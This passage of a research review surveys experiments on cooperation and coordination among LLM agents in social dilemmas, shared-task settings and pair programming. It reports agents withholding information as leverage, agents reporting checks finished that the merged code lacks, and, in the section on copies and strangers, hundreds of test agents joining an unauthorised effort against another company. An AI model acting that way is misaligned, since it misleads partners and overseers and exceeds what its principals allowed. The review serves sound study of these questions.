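The largest comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and reports 51,906 trials, although the exact count is uncertain because the paper also gives 54,560 for one part of the experiment alone. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Affonso labeled the options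 with neutral letters so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the models' choices.

The models played alike when they had to compete or coordinate. Affonso measures this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across models divided by their average), which was 0.06 for success at coordinating and 0.11 for strategic depth, or how many steps ahead a player thinks about what others will choose. Cooperation rates varied more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

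That 48-fold gap is not a like-for-like comparison. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, GPT-5 Nano among them, played each other, themselves and a set of scripted opponents, five times in each pairing. The nine most advanced models met only the scripted opponents, once each. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will score higher or lower depending on whom it meets. Comparisons among the sixteen cheaper models avoid this problem:

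| What differs | Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% → 38.5% → 6.3% |
| Generation, Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% → 56.8% |
| Size | GPT-4.1 Nano → GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.1% → 38.5% |
| Size | GPT-5 Nano → GPT-5 Mini | 1.5% → 6.3% |
| Reasoning off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% → 39.3% |
| Reasoning off → on | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% → 26.5% |
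| Separate reasoning model | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% |

OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, while Google's cooperated more. The larger model cooperated more in both OpenAI pairs. Reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation in Claude and Gemini, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its counterpart. Affonso finds that the developer's identity explains more of the variation in his sample than size, reasoning or generation does. The sample includes only one model each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, so this finding gives little basis for predicting how the next release will behave.

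The same model can also look generous in one experiment and selfish in another. Llama-3.3-70B, the best contributor in the sanctions experiment, cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's trials, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens when it could join a group with sanctions, but chose to contribute in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-off games. The experiments differ in whether agents know when the game will end, whether their opponents are hostile and whether they can reward others. Each of these differences could matter more than which model is playing.

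The most recent models in the survey are GPT-5.4, at 48.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%. Affonso published in April 2026, so his results do not cover models released in the second half of the year.

### Three explanations for defection

A model might defect because it cannot work out the consequences, because it works them out and finds that defecting would benefit it, or because it was prompted to maximise its own score.

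If models fail to cooperate because they cannot work out the consequences of their choices, better reasoning should help them cooperate wherever cooperation serves their own interests. The 2024 lake experiments fit this explanation. Some of the play in Affonso's survey also looks confused. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent had defected, so an opponent could do better by defecting.

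In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round public goods game. People start this game by contributing about half their tokens and gradually cut back, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when told the game might continue indefinitely, but did not cut back in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo infers that they recall a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working one out from the rules. Larger models settled at slightly lower contributions than smaller ones.

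In Li and Shirado's first test, GPT-4o contributed less as it reasoned more, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for its behaviour. It reasoned correctly about the payoffs, since a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back.

A model that correctly works out how to maximise its own payoff should defect in one-off games, cooperate while its partner can still retaliate, and defect in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro did almost this in Affonso's games, cooperating 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes similar behaviour in an older Gemini model, which cooperated only 2.2% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, although it gained nothing by doing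 so. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have considered that the game was ending.

Another test of this explanation is whether cooperation continues once the reason for it is gone. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, with separate groups for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each player started with 10 tokens and chose what share of their wealth to contribute each round. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.3 of each token they contributed. But wealth carried over between rounds, so each player would have finished with 590,490 tokens if everyone had always contributed everything, compared with 10 if nobody had contributed.

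Some groups contained one or two "anchors", programs that always contributed everything. Without them, contributions began at about 55% of wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round in the baseline condition. One anchor stopped the decline, and two made contributions rise slowly. Publishing each player's contribution helped about as much as one anchor.

The agents also stated how much they expected the others to contribute. Relative to that expectation, agents in groups with anchors contributed less than agents in groups without them, which suggests that they were partly free-riding on the anchors' contributions. The researchers then told the agents that they would play once more, with nine strangers. Most returned to self-interest, and having played alongside anchors made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting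 it. Their results are equally consistent with agents that, like many sensible people, cooperate when others do and more rounds will follow.

The most persistent defectors earned less than they could have, so shrewd selfishness does not explain their behavior. In Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. One scripted opponent, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects scores 14 points, while one who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects scores 32. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, so it gave up most of the extra points from cooperating. In the sanctions experiment, o1-mini's groups earned 39.8 tokens a round, while Llama-3.3-70B's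 earned 46.8 under the same rules.

When both players know which round is last, the textbook argument for defecting from the start assumes that both reason the same way. Neither can be punished for defecting in the last round, so both will. Cooperating in the round before then gains nothing either, and the same logic applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Tit-for-tat does not reason this way, so the argument does not hold against it. GPT-5 Nano may have applied the argument to opponents it does not fit, or it may have considered only the payoffs for a single round. In either case, more reasoning about how its opponents would respond in later rounds would have made it more cooperative.

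The prompt also clearly matters, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first. But that instruction is not the whole explanation, because reasoning models also defect without it. Li and Shirado and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no such goal, yet o1 and o1-mini mostly kept their points and tokens.

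A weaker version of the explanation may still hold. When a prompt describes a game and counts points, models may infer that they should score as many as possible, and reasoning models may be more likely to do so. In the sanctions experiment, the prompt for choosing a group included an instruction to reason deeply about "the best strategy". Affonso planned to vary how the prompt described the goal but did not do so at scale, so his survey cannot show whether this explanation is right. Games in which an agent loses nothing by helping can at least distinguish inability from self-interest.

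None of the three explanations accounts for why OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions over successive generations. Differences in training are the most obvious possible explanation. Li and Shirado suspect that training models on people's judgements of their answers teaches them to be generous, and that reasoning techniques bring in a competitive tendency from poker programs, which were built for a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They offer no direct evidence for the second idea, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated almost as much with its thinking mode on as off.

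### Obedience or failure?

The agents in *CoopEval* were told to maximise their own points, so those that defected in one-off games were following instructions. An agent that cooperated anyway would be acting against its principal's interests, and few people would want it to negotiate for them.

This is a good objection to calling such models selfish, but it doesn't make the outcome any better. Deployed agents will get similar instructions. A company that sends an agent to buy steel will ask for a low price and is unlikely to mention the supplier's welfare. If both sides' agents follow such instructions in a social dilemma, both principals lose. Business differs from a one-off game because firms usually deal with each other more than once and can sue. An agent therefore needs to recognise when cooperating serves its principal, which a one-off game cannot test.

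For that purpose, a high overall cooperation rate is the wrong thing to look for. A good delegate would cooperate with partners who cooperate and stop when they cheat. Affonso's data show how often each model cooperated after either move by its opponent:

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
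| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These figures depend less on the mix of opponents than the overall rates do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash behave nearly as a principal would want in a long relationship. However, Gemini 3 Flash almost never forgives, so a single misunderstanding could permanently end cooperation.

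Affonso's table implies that a principal who replaced GPT-4o Mini with the newer GPT-5 Mini would raise their delegate's defection rate from about 50% to 94%, although he writes that the newer model would defect 33 times as often. The smaller increase is still large for a routine upgrade, and the delegate's partners would have no warning of it.

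## Can agents work together when their interests do not conflict?

In almost all the games discussed so far, an agent could gain something by letting the group down, at least in the short run. When all agents want the same outcome, they have no such incentive, so any failure must have another cause. Contracts and penalties work by changing which choices benefit an agent, so they may do little for agents that misunderstand each other or never ask for what they need. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as models improve, and several experiments from 2026 allow a first check.

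### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model to work in a simulated company for twenty rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces from others, send pieces it holds and submit finished tasks, any number of times. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

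Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so sending a piece to another agent raises the group's earnings without changing the sender's. Every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others, so an agent that follows its instructions should always help.

The best policy is a simple one in which each agent asks for everything it lacks, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so each agent can complete ten sets of tasks in twenty rounds. Ten agents with two tasks at a time can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted program that followed this policy averaged 204.

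The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version the program sent out every request, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The researchers also tried two remedies with nothing automated. One paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared, and the other added the three steps of the best policy to the prompt. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted program's 204, averaged over five runs:

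| Model | Unaided | Asking automated | Sharing automated | Bonus for sharing | Steps in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 33% | 37% |
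| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but asked badly. Its groups reached 86% when the program asked for them, but only 26% when they had to ask for themselves. o3's problem was sharing. It reached 95% once the program shared for it, so it could clearly ask and submit.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which answered only about 60% of requests. A task needs four pieces of information, so if each request had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. The researchers also searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting, and found mentions of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information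 as "a great bargaining chip". The bonus nearly tripled o3's output.

Some of this withholding may have come from misunderstanding the rules. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep what it needed, even though senders always keep a copy of what they send.

The diagnosis is weaker for o3-mini. Unaided, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. When the program sent the requests, o3-mini still answered 76% of them, but it failed to submit about four in ten of the tasks for which it already had every piece. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle. GPT-5-mini is also hard to classify, because the three steps in the prompt helped it more than the bonus did. It may not have interpreted "cooperate" as answering every request.

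Spelling out the steps raised the output of all eight models, and a principal can try it with almost no effort. A third remedy, hiding the other agents' earnings, public messages and each agent's own earlier notes, had mixed results. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled from a very low level, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%.

Capability made no clear difference to output in this experiment. The correlation between a model's output and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, was 0.16. With only eight models, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance. All eight models date from 2025, and each worked only with copies of itself.

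### Two programmers, one codebase

Paired programming is closer to the work that companies already give to agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from twelve open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each must add a different feature. One might change how a library saves images while the other adds a backup step to the same process.

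Each agent sees only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the code, but the two can exchange messages at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. The researchers had checked that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution. In 77% of tasks, however, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted, so agents that ignored each other were likely to make conflicting changes.

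For comparison, a single agent did both halves of the same tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | −42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | −45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | −61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | −38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | −27% |

Overall, the five models solved 46% fewer tasks in pairs than alone, which Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports as a loss of nearly half. After adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers put the loss at 41%.

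A single agent has the advantage of seeing both assignments, but dividing the work does not by itself explain why pairs of agents do worse. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, while pairs of agents solved three in ten. Weak programming does not fully explain the gap either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

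The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits, but pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. The agents mostly used messages to settle who would edit which lines. In one failed run, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use, so the two halves did not work together. An early plan helped prevent conflicts. Edits conflicted in 29% of runs that opened with a plan and in 52% of the others.

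The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about the partner | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan, then writes code as if the partner's work will not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at particular lines and reports it finished, but the merged code lacks it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

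Stanford HAI describes an exchange in which one agent warned that an addition would cause a conflict. Its partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so.

Agents in these runs broke commitments even though they had nothing to gain by doing so, and their partners could not see the other copy of the code to check. Even agents with no reason to cheat would therefore need monitoring. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents make promises their partners can verify, for example by pasting in the exact definition of a function that both will use.

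Larger teams succeeded less often. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. This was a small test, and its tasks were evidently easier than average, since pairs in the full study had a much lower success rate.

### Newer models and stricter rules

A newer model lost just as much from working in a pair. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Claude Opus 4.6 agent working alone solved 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks, while two working as equals solved 13.

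Du and colleagues then tested their own system, also called Relic, on the same tasks with the same model. When its agents run into trouble, they propose working rules, such as requiring a review of any change to code that others depend on. Once the agents adopt a rule, software applies it to their later work. Two Opus 4.6 agents using Relic solved 28 tasks, only two more than one agent working alone but more than twice as many as a pair without Relic.

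The researchers also ran Relic on the full benchmark, after removing 183 tasks they judged broken. It solved 79% of the remaining 469 tasks, compared with 59% for the best earlier system of equal partners and 74% for the best earlier system with one agent in charge. They held the model constant only in the 47-task comparison, so better models may account for some of these differences. The researchers also had a stake in the result because they developed Relic.

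Another of their experiments tested separately the effects of knowing rules and having to follow them. When new agents joined software projects, the resulting programs passed 25% of tests if the agents inherited no rules, 35% if the agents could read an earlier team's rules, and 41% if software also enforced those rules. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 to nearly 16 percentage points.

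Some evidence suggests that stronger models cope better with larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning by agents that share a physical task, found that average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held comparatively steady, while a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation better than the Opus 4.6 result does.

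### Copies and strangers

Agents have coordinated on a far larger scale outside these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents under test joined in a single unauthorised effort against another company (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The incident is evidence that large numbers of copies of one model can coordinate when they pursue the same goal. It does not provide a failure rate to compare with the experiments, and the agents did not have to reconcile the interests of different principals. Agents representing two companies would have to find terms that suit both, and they might run on models that behave differently.

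Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, show that different habits can cause agents a lot of trouble even when their interests are identical. They tested agents that had never interacted in nine very simple games in which both players shared a single score. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with copies of themselves, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

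In one of the games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Bob can see only a light, which Alice can turn on or leave off without losing points. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. Either player can end the game early with a score of a point or less.

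Alice should remove the wall rather than use the light. The light would be the better choice if the players had agreed on what it meant, but they have not, and a wrong reading loses 10 points. Pairs of different models nevertheless scored well below 5 on average. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary but then decided that "on" naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it naturally meant "dog".

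Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention consistently, so it did well with its own copies. Other models were not consistent. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 behaved as if a copy would understand its signal, but it had no stable signal. This weakens the hope that copies will coordinate simply because they reason alike.

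More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that larger ones missed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues solved this particular problem by giving every agent the same written principles for coordinating with an unfamiliar partner. Pairs of different models then consistently took the safe 5 points. To use this remedy in practice, competing developers would first have to agree on the text.

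## Which rules make cooperation hold, and does it survive competition between agents?

Hayler and colleagues' written principles worked because the agents in their games shared one score and had nothing to gain by ignoring good advice. In a social dilemma, an agent that ignores the advice scores higher, so cooperation is more dependable if the rules make cooperating the higher-scoring choice. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms that can do this: repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each one works. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

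### Repetition and reputation

Suppose the same two players keep meeting, and after every round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called the grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. If neither defects, each can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects in the first round gets 3 points at once, but only 1 in each later round:

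3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if the game lasts at least one more round on average. *CoopEval* set δ to 0.8, at which permanent cooperation is worth 10 points and immediate defection is worth 7.

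The players must not know which round will be the last, or the threat of punishment would unravel backwards from it.

Repetition doesn't help agents that meet a new partner each round. Reputation can replace it if each agent sees how its new partner treated earlier ones. An agent that defects still gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, because later partners see its record and defect against it.

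Reputation requires more information, however. A player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat has a defection on its own record. If others punish that defection, players have a reason not to punish cheats. One solution is the standing norm, under which a player loses its good reputation only by defecting against someone who still has one. To apply this norm, a player has to know what its partner did, whom the partner did it to, and how that third player had behaved before.

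### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. The game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 point is enough, because a defector gains only 1 point in the original game. The players don't need future rounds or trust in each other, as long as the payment is certain.

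A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. A good plan for this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting independently, because the mediator then defects for B. If B acts independently, the mediator defects for A, so A does as well as by defecting itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. But if the mediator also cooperates when only one player delegates, the other player can defect and collect 3.

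Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in any game with an outcome that every player prefers to an existing equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, another round must also be likely enough. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because nobody gains by behaving differently if everyone expects everyone else to defect and to reject every contract. Theory therefore can't predict which mechanism will work best with real agents.

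### Six models, four games

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The newest of these models date from late 2025. The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 get 5 each, but one who drops to 4 gets 6. A seller can gain 1 in this way from any shared price above 2.

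Under repetition and reputation, the agents played fifteen rounds and saw the results of the last three. The researchers gave later rounds less weight, to reflect a 20% chance that the game would end after any given round. The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the game used the winner. A contract took effect only if every player signed it, and the program then applied the payments.

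The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The averages for each game, worked out here from the payoffs they report, show large differences:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
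| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average and were the only mechanism to work well in the public goods game, where the other mechanisms have to influence two other players at once. The ranking of repetition and mediation is less certain, because the reported margins of error (0.14 and 0.08) are large compared with the gap between their averages.

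The agents mostly cooperated for selfish reasons, in keeping with their instructions. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the agents' written reasoning, the most common justifications were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The mechanisms are designed to give agents these reasons to cooperate.

Reputation did badly from the first round. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners between 50% and 100% of the time before any agent had a record. Afterwards, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They also cooperated less when given the longer records that the standing norm requires than when given shorter ones. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble using long histories.

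Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. Of the contracts the agents wrote for the public goods game, 94% made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' contracts did this only 50% to 67% of the time. Usually at least one proposal won the approval of every player, and nearly everyone then signed the winning contract. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

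A contract that raises the group's total can still leave one signatory worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average has a very wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Whoever Claude was acting for would care more about Claude's own score than about the group's average.

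The ranking almost reverses in the stag hunt, where an agent has nothing to gain by letting its partner down. Two successful hunters get 5 points each. The agents averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did especially badly with contracts. For weaker models, the extra complexity of contracts may do more harm than good when the only problem is doubt about what the partner will do.

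### When successful agents spread

A mechanism might work among today's agents and still fail later, if the agents that exploit it earn more and principals switch to them. Evolutionary game theorists study this with replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoff. If x is the share of a population that cooperates, its share in the next generation is

x′ = x × (average payoff of cooperators) / (average payoff of everyone)

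Suppose half of a large population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, half defects, and players meet at random. Cooperators get 2 points half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Defectors get 3 or 1, for an average of 2. The overall average is 1.5, so the cooperators' share falls to 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 33%. The contract described above reverses the process, because a cooperator then always gets 2 and a defector always gets 1:

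| Generation | Cooperators, no contract | Average payoff | Cooperators, with contract | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.50 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.33 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.17 | 80% | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.05 | 89% | 1.89 |

Without the contract, each defector does better than the cooperators around it, yet everyone becomes poorer as defectors spread.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their six models in place of the two strategies, to represent users who switch to whichever model earns more. The models started with equal shares, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps using a formula that weights payoffs exponentially. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediation or contracts. They did not run this simulation with reputation.

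The result for repetition is the most encouraging because repetition needs no outside enforcer, but it was also the furthest from full cooperation before selection. Much of the improvement came from removing models that played badly. A model can also do well at first because others are easy to exploit, then decline as those others disappear. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

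This kind of simulation can only change the shares of models already in it. It never adds a new agent built to exploit the cooperative population that selection has produced, as a competitor in a real market might.

### Strategies handed down

Two experiments with models from 2024 let the agents' strategies vary. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied cultural evolution, in which behaviour spreads because new agents learn from earlier ones. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units and played twelve rounds. In each round, one agent in a pair could give any amount to the other, who received double. No two agents met twice, but donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

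After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Every agent had instructions to finish with as many units as possible.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed. A randomly chosen Claude agent from the first generation planned to give 40% of its units in its opening move, while one from the tenth planned to give 62%. For GPT-4o, the planned opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

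Initial generosity seems to have mattered as much as the model. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold may never recover, although five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

Donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's societies became somewhat richer with this option, though agents used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer, a pattern similar to that of high-effort o3-mini in the sanctions experiment.

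When Vallinder and Hughes cut the donors' information from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents. *CoopEval* instead found that information about partners' partners harmed cooperation. The two tests used different models, and Vallinder and Hughes let each model play only with copies of itself, which may make an agent's record easier to interpret. It is still unclear how much history an agent should see.

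Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies in advance, which the researchers turned into computer programs. One advantage of this approach is that a user can read and test a strategy before letting an agent use it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. With the simplest prompt, the average payoffs per round were:

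| Strategy's author | Cooperative vs cooperative | Cooperative vs aggressive | Aggressive vs cooperative | Aggressive vs aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

An aggressive newcomer among GPT-4o's cooperators would earn 2.09 a round while the cooperators earn about 3, so it would not spread. A lone cooperator among aggressive players would also earn less than the others. In a large population of these two types, the figures imply that cooperators gain ground if they exceed about 22% of the population for GPT-4o, or 9% for Claude, and die out if they fall below that share.

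Chance matters more in small populations. The researchers used a Moran process, which at each step copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and replaces another player, chosen at random, with the copy. In their illustrative run, eight of the twelve players were aggressive at the start, and all twelve were aggressive after 29 steps.

Prompts also affected the outcome. When the models criticised and rewrote their first drafts, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones against both types of opponent, so selection in a large population would favour them from any starting point. The same was true when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as trade talks, before presenting the game. The models are from 2024, but the structure of the result is consistent with *CoopEval*, in that cooperation can withstand exploitation when two players meet repeatedly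 and can respond to each other's moves.

### Hundreds of agents

Agents find it much harder to respond to a defector in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier method to games with many players. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Half of the prompts were for strategies that served the group, with words such as "altruistic", and half were for strategies that served the agent's own interests.

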